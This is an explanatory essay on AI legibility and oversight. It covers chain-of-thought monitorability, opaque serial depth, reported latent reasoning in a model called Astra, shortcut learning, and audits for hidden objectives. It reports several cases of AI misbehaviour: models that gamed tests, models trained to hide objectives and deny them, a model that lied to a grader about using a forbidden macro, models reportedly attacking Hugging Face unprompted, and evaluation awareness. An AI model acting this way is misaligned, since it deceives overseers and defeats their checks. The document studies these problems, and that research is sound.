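| Google's job scheduling | Readable rule ahead, by its developers' account | Wasted or interrupted computing | Easy | Google | Readable rule |

The performance gap between readable and unreadable systems explains the two clearest outcomes, and its size probably depends on how much people have already condensed the input. Google's rule uses only two ratios for each machine, so a short formula can capture most of what matters. Elluswamy estimates that Tesla's network has to reduce about two billion input tokens to two commands, steering and acceleration. The contrast between the loan models from Chen and colleagues and from Nubank also fits this pattern.

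Testing matters because legibility can partly replace it. Stockfish's developers could play tens of thousands of games and simply count the results, so they had little need to know how the network reached its scores. A car company can't do the same with fatal crashes. Suppose it wants to show that its cars have fewer than one per 100 million miles. If the true rate were exactly one, the chance of driving N million miles without a fatal crash would be

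e^(−N/100),

which falls to 5% only at about 300 million miles. That is more than Waymo had driven by June 2026, and a major software update would make the earlier miles less relevant. Readable intermediate outputs give engineers far more to test. They can check whether the system detected each pedestrian in millions of recorded scenes, instead of waiting for a few rare crashes. Armed forces have a similar problem, since they can't rehearse a real war.

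But easy testing doesn't always favour the network. Google could test scheduling rules in a simulator and still valued readable code, because engineers have to repair systems that break after passing their tests. When the readable option performs at least as well, even a small benefit such as easier repair is enough to decide the choice.

It also matters whether the company choosing a system bears the consequences when it fails. Google suffers directly when its own data centres fail, so it has good reason to value easier debugging. Waymo operates its cars without a driver to share the blame, although passengers and other road users bear much of the physical risk. With Tesla's supervised software, the driver is supposed to catch the network's mistakes. This may have made it easier for Tesla to give up a design that it knew was easier to debug, though Elluswamy's stated reasons were all about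 performance and scale.

These cases are not a random sample. Stockfish is well documented because its developers publish their tests, and the account of the scheduling rule comes from the company that built AlphaEvolve and now sells it. Sutton chose his examples of hand-built knowledge losing to computation because they supported his lesson. Contests that one side won easily may have left little record. No neural network seriously challenged ordinary accounting software, so nobody counts it as a win for readable systems. The cases can suggest which conditions matter, but not how often competition favours each kind of system.

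Tesla's driverless service could provide a better test. Because Tesla no longer shares responsibility with a driver in that service, it should have more reason to add independent checks like Waymo's. If it instead leaves the network largely unchecked and publishes crash and mileage data showing a crash rate as low as Waymo's, the case for readable parts in driverless cars will be much weaker.

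## Are language models now reasoning less in readable text?

Chess programs and self-driving systems became harder to read as they improved, but language models at first became easier to read. Developers found that a model solves harder problems if it writes out its working, so they trained models to produce long chains of thought. The readable text was a by-product. In terms of the Price equation, buyers who paid for performance were also selecting for legibility.

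The link between solving hard problems and reasoning in readable text had weakened by December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still needed text for long reasoning, but it could solve much harder problems than earlier models without writing out any reasoning, and OpenAI expected the trend to continue.

### Why a transformer has to write things down

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks that pass each token's vector up through a fixed stack of layers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information in this design can move from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones, but can't move back down the stack. So a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it as a token, which then enters at the bottom of the stack.

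Suppose a model with 40 layers has to work out what a borrower will owe after 36 months of irregular payments. Each month's balance depends on the one before. If each month takes four layers, the model can calculate ten months in one pass. If it writes down the tenth balance, it can start the next pass from that figure, so it needs to write down only three intermediate balances to finish the calculation.

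Korbak and colleagues distinguish this need to think out loud from a propensity to do so. A model that could work out a single month's balance internally may write down the steps anyway, because the people whose text it learned from often did. A change in training could remove that habit, but a transformer would still need text for a long enough calculation.

A model that needs to write out its reasoning could still, in principle, give its tokens private meanings that people can't read. In practice, models tend to use words as people do because they learn so much from human writing. Korbak and colleagues also warn that some harmful actions may not take much reasoning.

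A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, needs less written reasoning because it runs some of its layers more than once before producing a token. If the 40-layer model ran all its layers twice, it could get through 20 months instead of ten. The number of loops can vary in a design that Geiping and colleagues published in 2025.

Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues at Meta published in 2024, feeds the vector from the model's last layer back into the first layer in place of a token. Researchers call such a vector a continuous thought. With enough continuous thoughts, the model could work through all 36 months and write only the final balance.

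Continuous thoughts also allow a different kind of training, in which gradient descent works backwards through each thought and adjusts its vector to whatever helps the next pass most. Gradient descent can't work backwards through the choice of a written token, because the transformer picks each token at random according to a list of probabilities. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects training through continuous thoughts to produce unreadable representations much more readily than reinforcement learning on text does. Reinforcement learning mostly searches among things the model might already have written.

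### How much a token and a vector can carry

A written token is a narrow channel. If a model chooses from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most

log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits,

or about 17. A vector of 10,000 sixteen-bit numbers could hold up to 160,000 bits, almost 10,000 times as much. The comparison makes latent reasoning look vastly more efficient than text, but it greatly overstates the advantage.

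Much of the vector's capacity is unusable because a network has to tolerate small errors. Changing the last digit of every number usually doesn't change what the model does, so those digits carry no useful information. The content is also sparse. Suppose a model has 100,000 features and 50 of them are active in a given vector. Specifying which 50 takes about 616 bits, and giving each a strength on a 16-point scale takes another 200. The total of 816 bits would fit into about 49 tokens.

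The text descriptions by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide a rough check. They were enough to recover 60–80% of the variance in a model's vectors, though each was about 500 tokens long and could hold at most 8,300 bits.

A transformer can also already pass a lot of information between tokens without writing it down. As it processes a new token, each layer can look up information from the vectors of earlier tokens at the same layer. The model needs written tokens only to send a result from a later layer back to the first. Continuous thoughts should therefore help most with long chains of dependent steps whose intermediate results are hard to put into a few words. A loan balance is easy to write down, so the model would lose very little by writing it.

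### Measuring how far a model can go without writing

In 2026, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed a measure called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through something people can interpret, such as a written token. Redwood Research has developed a specific version. It breaks the computation into simple operations that each combine two numbers into one, then counts the longest unbroken chain of them. For a standard transformer, the answer is roughly

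depth = layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context⌉ + 17).

Width is the number of entries in a vector, context is the number of tokens the model is processing, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because a computer can add numbers in pairs, so eight numbers take three rounds of addition and 8,192 take 13.

For a hypothetical model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps. Changing the design has very different effects:

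| Hypothetical design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer answering at once | 6,880 |
| Same model writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning first | 6,880 |
| Same model with twice the context | 6,960 |
| Same model running its layers twice for each token | 13,760 |
| Same model using 1,000 continuous thoughts | 6,880,000 |

Written reasoning of any length doesn't increase the opaque depth, because every token ends the opaque stretch of computation. Neither do written notes passed between models. Looping a model's layers doesn't necessarily increase the depth either, since a developer could replace 120 separate layers with two passes through the same 60.

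According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and the depth of open models has not grown much in recent years. Developers can calculate a model's depth from its design alone, before training it. Monitorability, the degree to which an observer can tell what a model is doing, is harder to measure because the result depends on which tasks and observers the researchers choose.

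But opaque serial depth is only an upper limit on a model's hidden step-by-step reasoning, and a model may use little of it. The measure also doesn't reflect most of what happens in later training, so a model's score would stay the same even if its chain of thought turned into gibberish. And it counts trivial operations the same as important ones. Redwood Research attributes the high score of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, to this flaw, but finds the extra depth of Kimi-K3, another open model, somewhat concerning.

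### What happened with GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, a model it was about to release. Hashim (2026) writes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the report relied on an anonymous source who knew about the model's development. Kahn (2026) writes in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that the recurrence covers only part of the model's architecture.

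Looping is attractive mostly because it is efficient. Hashim explains that it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model, and Kahn notes that many businesses were complaining about the cost of the best models. Suppose looping doubles the computation for each token but lets a model answer after 50 tokens instead of 200. The total computation falls by half, which makes the answer cheaper for the customer, but anyone checking the model has 150 fewer tokens to read.

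The report alarmed many AI safety researchers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that, if true, it might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. Others worried less about Astra than about rivals copying and extending the technique.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4, released in 2023 before developers trained models to reason at length in text, could not do much in a single step. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra still has to write out long reasoning. It would be closer to the hypothetical model that runs its layers twice, with a depth of 13,760, than to the one with a depth in the millions. But Redwood Research points out that even a doubling through looping equals years of ordinary growth in depth.

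It is unclear exactly what OpenAI built. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence, and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited it to keep the reasoning legible. Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI disputes The Information's account. The company told Mills that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was not intentional.

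OpenAI disclosed that Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. Redwood Research thinks the cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it.

TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that Greenblatt and Pachocki had both helped write the paper by Korbak and colleagues. The paper recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice must also report their model evaluations to a regulator.

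OpenAI measured the drop, published it and released Astra on September 3. It evidently decided that the loss of legibility did not outweigh the model's other merits. Astra was more capable, and Pachocki describes it as significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A company can therefore accept a less legible model partly on safety grounds, although outsiders then have more difficulty checking whether the model is safer.

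### Better prediction and unwritten reasoning

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has measured how hard a maths problem models can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model AISI tested managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

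These times are estimates of difficulty, and a student's minutes don't translate directly into steps of computation. Still, if Astra's depth is at most twice GPT-4's, depth alone probably doesn't explain such a large jump.

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) gives other reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on reading chains of thought. He writes that better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, has made models much more capable even when they write no reasoning, and that models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.

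The remaining reason is how people use the models. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish what a model writes in its chain of thought, because a model under pressure to produce good-looking reasoning could learn to leave things out. But models now reason while they talk to people, exchange messages with other AI systems and use tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to avoid rewarding or punishing the reasoning as well.

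Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, including Pachocki, studied these causes more systematically in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (published November 10, 2026). They examined the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on other models' text. They measured monitorability indirectly, by how well a model performs without a chain of thought and how well it can control what it writes in one.

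Wang and colleagues found that better pretraining and some changes to the architecture improved models' ability to reason without text. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, since a model that can reason without text or control what it writes may not do so in ordinary use. They still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

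The usual measure of success in pretraining is perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next token:

perplexity = 2^(average bits of surprise per token).

A model's perplexity falls as it gets better at predicting the next token. If it always gives the correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, and raising that probability to 1/4 lowers the perplexity to 4. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity after pretraining are consistently better at reasoning without text later.

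A likely explanation is that human writing skips steps. A textbook may print the answer straight after the problem, and a model that can solve the problem in a single pass will predict the answer better than one that can't. Pretraining would then reward calculating without written steps whenever the text omits them.

This matters more for competition than the dispute over looping. Developers could agree to avoid recurrent depth, but they would still compete to build models that predict text well, because that makes the models better at almost everything. Pachocki said in September that monitoring would get harder for reasons that did not depend on architecture. The November study partly supports this, though it also found that some architectural changes make monitoring harder.

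A model that reasons without text doesn't necessarily use alien concepts. Despite its title, Pachocki's essay offers no evidence that Astra uses concepts people could not grasp. A model that solves a competition problem without writing out its reasoning may be using the same algebra as a student. In that case, interpretability tools could recover some of the reasoning. Pachocki hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that directly access a network's internals.

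### The monitorability tax

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study done at OpenAI before Astra, measured what developers would have to give up to keep more of a model's reasoning in text. The researchers gave models tasks, then asked a second model, the monitor, to identify something about what the first had done. For example, they set coding problems that were impossible to solve honestly. If a model's code passed all the tests, the model must have cheated, so the researchers could check whether the monitor had noticed.

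They scored monitorability as

(share of real cases the monitor catches) × (share of other cases it correctly clears).

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and wrongly flags 10% of honest runs scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Guessing at random scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores zero.

Other tasks tested whether the monitor could see how a model had reached a correct answer. In one physics problem, the model has to work out the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Experts listed three valid methods, each based on known principles of relativity, and the monitor succeeded if it found one of them in the text. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this test assumes the model is not using "alien or novel" concepts. A model that solved the problem in a way unknown to physicists would look the same as one that used a familiar method and didn't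 write it down.

Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A developer can therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can do about as well on the tasks and is easier to monitor, but it uses more total computation per answer. They call this extra computation a monitorability tax. It is a fairly clean measure of how much more computation legible reasoning takes, because the models are of the same general type and do the same tasks. The loan models from Nubank and from Chen and colleagues, by contrast, used different data.

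Suppose the large model costs 1 cent per answer and the smaller one, which writes out more of its reasoning, costs 1.5 cents. A bank that uses the smaller model for a million loan applications a year would pay an extra $5,000, far less than the cost of one serious hidden fault. A free chatbot that answers a billion questions a day would pay an extra $5 million a day, and most of its answers matter very little. The extra cost grows with the number of answers, while the benefit depends on how much the buyer could lose from each one. Competition could therefore preserve written reasoning in lending and shorten it in chatbots. But if chatbots bring in most of the money, developers may stop offering the smaller models that suit banks.

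The swap is also limited to cases where the larger model reasons briefly, because the smaller one can then make up the difference by reasoning for longer. No smaller model can replace the largest one on problems that only the largest can solve, at its highest setting. Companies competing to have the most capable model therefore can't escape the trade-off by paying for more computation. The tax may have risen since 2025 if smaller models have also become better at reasoning without text.

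### Why text may last

Researchers found the written reasoning of the generation of models before Astra quite reliable. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues had a language model grade whether a person could follow each chain of thought and whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored well on difficult problems. In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor.

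Guan and colleagues also followed two large reinforcement-learning runs, for the models o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose early in both runs and then mostly held steady, apart from a noticeable dip in the middle of the second. They had reason to expect a decline, since ordinary language is wordier than it needs to be and training might compress it. Two runs are not much evidence, but they show that heavy training for correct answers doesn't always make text unreadable.

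The best reason to expect written reasoning to last is that transformers still need it. Redwood Research calculates that developers could make standard transformers many orders of magnitude larger without increasing their opaque serial depth much. So unless developers switch architectures, models will keep writing out their reasoning on sufficiently long problems. If customers give them longer tasks, the total amount of written reasoning could even grow while easy steps make up a smaller share of it.

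Switching to continuous thoughts also has drawbacks. In pretraining, a transformer can process a whole document at once because every token is already available. A model has to produce continuous thoughts one after another, since each depends on the last, and this makes training slower. Text is also convenient for notes that a model will need hours later, or that another model or a person has to use.

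Developers themselves benefit from readable reasoning. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a US think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct what had happened. Such incidents also harm OpenAI, so it has a commercial reason to keep its models' reasoning readable.

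Pachocki goes further and expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold up progress in AI. A company whose models are easy to monitor could then move faster than its rivals. But this advantage exists only if companies, or the governments that oversee them, hold back models they can't monitor well, and OpenAI released Astra despite the drop.

It may also be possible to restore some of what has been lost. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model for writing reasoning that is informative about its own output. The measure is mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning C reduces uncertainty about the output Y:

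I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C).

If a model approves half of a group of loan applications, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty about each decision. If the reasoning lets the reader predict the decision correctly 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has provided about 0.53 bits. The method improved monitorability in three models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, and it also helped with unmodified models.

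Reasoning that predicts a decision may still omit the reason for it. When Claude Sonnet 4 acted as a loan officer, its explanations could have scored well on mutual information even when they left out the influence of the applicant's religion. This kind of training is therefore more promising for keeping reasoning in text than for making that text complete.

Customers may not get to see the reasoning text, even when it is readable. OpenAI has hidden its models' full chains of thought since o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Pachocki says the main purpose was to avoid pressure to make the reasoning look good, and a secondary one was to stop rivals from training their own models on it. Guan and colleagues had to leave Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 models and Anthropic's Claude 4 models out of part of their study because those companies gave outside users only summaries of the reasoning. Korbak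 and colleagues make no recommendation about publishing full chains of thought, since complaints about embarrassing passages could push developers to clean them up. A bank that buys such a model may have only a summary to show an applicant it turns down, even if the developer can read every step.

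## Does looking inside a model make it better?

The bank in the earlier example could prefer a readable loan model because its staff would catch faults they would miss in an unreadable one. Researchers have mostly tested this assumption on shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right answer in training data but fail in real use. A model that relies on a shortcut can score as well on ordinary tests as one that does the task properly.

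The standard example of a shortcut is Clever Hans, a horse in early 1900s Berlin that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts that the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer. The horse was responding to cues in the questioner's posture. Pfungst learned this from a well-chosen test, without knowing anything about the horse's brain. Inspecting an AI model is worthwhile only if it finds flaws that good tests would miss, or finds them with less effort, and if developers can fix them.

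### Horses, hospital markers and asthma

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied an image classifier of an older type that recognised horses very accurately in a public collection of 9,963 photographs. To see why, they divided the classifier's score for each photograph among its pixels:

f(x) = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d

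Here f(x) is the score for "horse" and each R is the share of that score that the method assigns to one pixel. Colouring the pixels by their shares produces a heatmap. The heatmap highlighted the horse and rider for a neural network trained on the same task, but for the older classifier it highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming the photograph's source.

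The researchers confirmed this by editing the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's answer, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the competition that used these photographs went many years without noticing the tags.

The neural network also used a shortcut. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added to make the pictures square, which was usually plain blue in pictures of aeroplanes. The researchers missed this when they looked through the heatmaps by hand, and found it only with a program that grouped similar heatmaps. They diagnosed both models but reported no repaired version of either.

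In medicine, the best-known shortcuts involve hospitals. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network trained on chest X-rays from two sources. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, while at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 1.2% did. The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Ranking the New York and NIH patients by hospital alone would have given an AUC of 0.861.

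The test in Indiana revealed this problem, and heatmaps helped explain it afterwards. A second network correctly identified which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

Zech and colleagues then trained a network on 20,000 patients chosen so that nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai. It scored 0.899 on patients from the same hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. A network trained on data with the same rate of pneumonia at both hospitals scored 0.739 and 0.732. Balancing the data nearly closed the gap, but the size of the gain in Indiana is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia. The balanced network still did worse there than the original one, which had learned from far more X-rays, so removing a shortcut does not always give a developer the best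 available model.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found similar problems in networks that detect COVID-19. They followed a common approach of combining positive X-rays from publications and websites with negative ones from a single hospital, so a network could get the diagnosis right just by recognizing the source. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

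Heatmaps highlighted the lungs in some X-rays, but also the edges of the picture and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues swapped these markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 in the negative one about a million-fold and lowered them in the positive one almost 300-fold, far more than swapping random patches of the same size did. They recommended collecting training data more carefully, but did not report a repaired network.

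A pneumonia model that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 provides a better argument for building systems from readable parts. The model showed how much each medical fact raised or lowered a patient's predicted risk of dying, so doctors could see that asthma lowered it. This pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had given pneumonia patients with asthma more intensive care, and these patients survived more often. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home might have sent home the patients who most needed treatment.

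Because asthma had its own term, the developers could remove or correct it without retraining the whole model. More records from similar hospitals would have contained the same pattern, so they would not have revealed the error. No one knows how much patients would have gained from the correction.

### Removing a shortcut from a language model

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) went further and measured what happened after they removed a shortcut. They built a classifier from a small language model, Pythia-70M, to read a biography and decide whether the person is a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly.

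The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find the 67 features that most affected the classifier's accuracy. They then looked at what activated each one and judged 55 to be irrelevant to the task, including features that promoted words associated with women. They set these features to zero and, in a further step, retrained the classifier on the same biased data. Finally, they tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

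| Classifier | Correct on profession | Answers that matched gender | Correct on profession in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about 50% of the time. The repaired classifier came close to that rate and was much more accurate, although its developers had used no new labelled examples. But the researchers had created the shortcut, and gender is easy to recognise in a list of features. The last row also matters for weighing the drawbacks of legibility, because a developer who can get balanced data can do equally well without reading any features.

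Later work made the method easier to use. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) found that it also works on Gemma-2-2B, a model about 30 times larger, when a language model judges the features. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) roughly matched its results on three language models by training a simple linear classifier on the features.

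### Would better test data have found the same flaws?

Sceptics can fairly object that testing the models on data from other sources would have exposed most of these flaws. Zech and colleagues found their problem this way. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) likewise found that COVID-19 models were accurate on X-rays from familiar sources but poor on those from new ones. Testing the older classifier on horse photographs without tags would also have lowered its score.

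However, a lower score can be hard to interpret. Suppose the horse classifier recognised every horse with a tag and 80% of the others. With tags on a fifth of the horse pictures, it would score

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 80% = 84%.

The model would score 80% on photographs without tags. Different cameras or poorer lighting could easily cause a drop of four percentage points. The developers would not know from the drop alone to look in the bottom left corner, but a heatmap of a single picture could show them where to look.

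New test data can also contain the same shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that a patient's position in the X-ray differed between positive and negative cases in both of their collections. Networks could also predict a patient's sex from X-rays taken at new hospitals. If men were more likely to test positive everywhere, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still do well at every hospital. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease, even though the networks kept half of their performance at new hospitals. Caruana's asthma pattern is similar.

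Developers can also inspect the data instead of the model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one cue, such as an X-ray's sharpness or contrast. If a detector can separate the COVID-19 cases from the others, a diagnostic model could use that cue as a shortcut. The researchers found such shortcuts in a collection that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three that medical professionals had curated. This check needs no access to the diagnostic model, but someone first has to think of the cue.

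According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, adding data does not necessarily cure shortcut learning, but collecting less biased and more accurately labelled data can reduce it. Developers therefore need to know what kind of bias to avoid. Inspecting the model is most useful for identifying that bias, and the fix is often to change the data.

### Shortcuts that explanations miss

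The horse tag was easy to recognise once a heatmap had highlighted it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help users who do not know what to look for. They trained image models on data with planted shortcuts and tried three kinds of explanation: scores for parts of the input, as in a heatmap, scores for concepts, and lists of the most influential training examples. None was effective at revealing an unknown shortcut, especially one that people can't easily see, such as a slight blur in the background. The scores for parts of the input also raised false alarms about models that had learned no shortcut.

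This result suggests that the famous cases are a biased sample. Researchers publish the shortcuts they find, and heatmaps are best at finding shortcuts a person can see in a picture. A model that relied on an alien concept would be much harder to catch, because even an accurate heatmap would highlight a region without showing what the model had detected there.

Other researchers have had more success. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), researchers planted five cues in sound recordings, and the classifiers learned to rely on four of them. An automated search clearly identified three of the four and raised no false alarms. It described the fourth, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound. Still, *Rigorous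 Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls detecting such cues a significant challenge for current methods.

Elaborate tools also often do no better than simple ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes that use a sparse autoencoder's features with ordinary probes that use a model's internal numbers directly. The autoencoder probes did better on only 2.2% of the datasets. When they could use every token in a passage, they did better on 19.6%, but giving the ordinary probes a similar advantage cut this to 8.7%. A 2026 survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, also finds that apparent gains can depend on how strong the method used for comparison is. The results vary by task, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines at steering a model. But a bank that already knows which concept it is worried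 about should usually try an ordinary probe first.

### Searching for hidden objectives

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an objective that a model was concealing. They asked four teams to investigate the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that put chocolate in recipes because it believed the scoring system used in training would reward this. Three of the four teams found the hidden motive, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

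Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model first learned from invented documents about 52 supposed biases in scoring systems, and how Anthropic then trained it to exploit 47 of them and conceal this. The documents were an important clue. In earlier work, AI auditors with a sparse autoencoder succeeded only when the autoencoder had learned from the same documents. The autoencoder may therefore have served mostly as a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

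An ordinary search engine could do the same job as written descriptions of a model's internals. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let AI auditors search only the text from the first stage of training, the auditors often found the relevant documents almost immediately, and the descriptions added no benefit. The descriptions helped auditors who had no training data, and those who had data from every stage but mostly searched the wrong part. They mainly helped auditors connect the model's odd habits with their causes, and did not significantly increase the number of habits the auditors found.

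This limits the commercial value of the tools. Developers can usually search their own training data, and customers who lack that data usually can't access the model's internals either. The main exceptions are models whose developers publish the weights but not the data.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared inspection and testing on a much larger scale. They trained 56 versions of an open language model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each examination.

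With an ordinary chat interface, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the target's internals, by having a second language model write many varied openings for the target to continue. Tools that read or altered the internals did worse than the best behavioural tools. These internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but did slightly worse than chat alone on models trained more strongly against confessing.

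Inspection did help in some cases. One group of models was sceptical about AI regulation when users asked about specific laws. The investigator found this in only one of 16 attempts by chatting, but in eight when a sparse autoencoder showed that features about regulation were active. However, the investigator found it in 15 attempts when using the varied openings.

Some of the failures happened because the investigator made poor use of the evidence. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that recognised the tests. The autoencoder found features about the format of programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far less capable than the best models available by December 2026, so a stronger one might do better with the same evidence. The researchers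 also trained each flaw into the model deliberately, and natural flaws may be spread more widely through a model.

Testing a model without looking inside it works best when the model talks about its flaw. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), such audits were more successful the more often a model mentioned its bias (a correlation of 0.79). *Pando* (2026) varied whether models explained their decisions faithfully. When they did, questioning them was at least as good as every method that used their internals. When the explanations were missing or misleading, the results favoured methods that calculate how much each part of the input affects the answer. Looking inside models should therefore become more valuable as they write down less of their reasoning.

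### Debugging models before release

Anthropic has also used internals to investigate flaws that it did not plant. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language, and the answers did not reveal why. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of the model's internals mentioned the other language long before the model wrote in it, as if the user were secretly a native speaker of it. They suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, looked for such examples, and found them. They did not report how the model's behaviour changed after any repair.

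*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a similar discovery in the training data for Tulu-3, an open language model. In a sample of 10,000 examples, features for mathematics in the questions tended to occur with features for hope in the answers, because many answers to mathematics problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3 had learned to produce the sentence too. A text search could have found it in seconds, but only if someone had thought to look for it.

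In other cases, the internals provided information about a motive. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, which are stored sequences of commands. It used one anyway and added a line saying it hadn't. Checking the code would reveal the macro, but the descriptions of the internals also included reasoning, absent from the model's written output, about how to mislead the grader. Anthropic covered this kind of unwritten reasoning about graders in the model's system card, the safety report it publishes with a new model.

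A model's internals can also show when a test is unreliable. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this suspicion in Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. On ten of the evaluations, they found signs in more than 5% of the transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned any suspicion. Among 50 ordinary coding sessions, the method flagged two, and both were about designing evaluations.

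Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to correct for this problem by suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested and examining how its behaviour changed. *Tim Hua's Shortform* explains that features related to evaluations had become more active during the later stages of the model's training. Suppressing such features improves the test rather than the model, but customers depend on such tests when they can't examine the model themselves.

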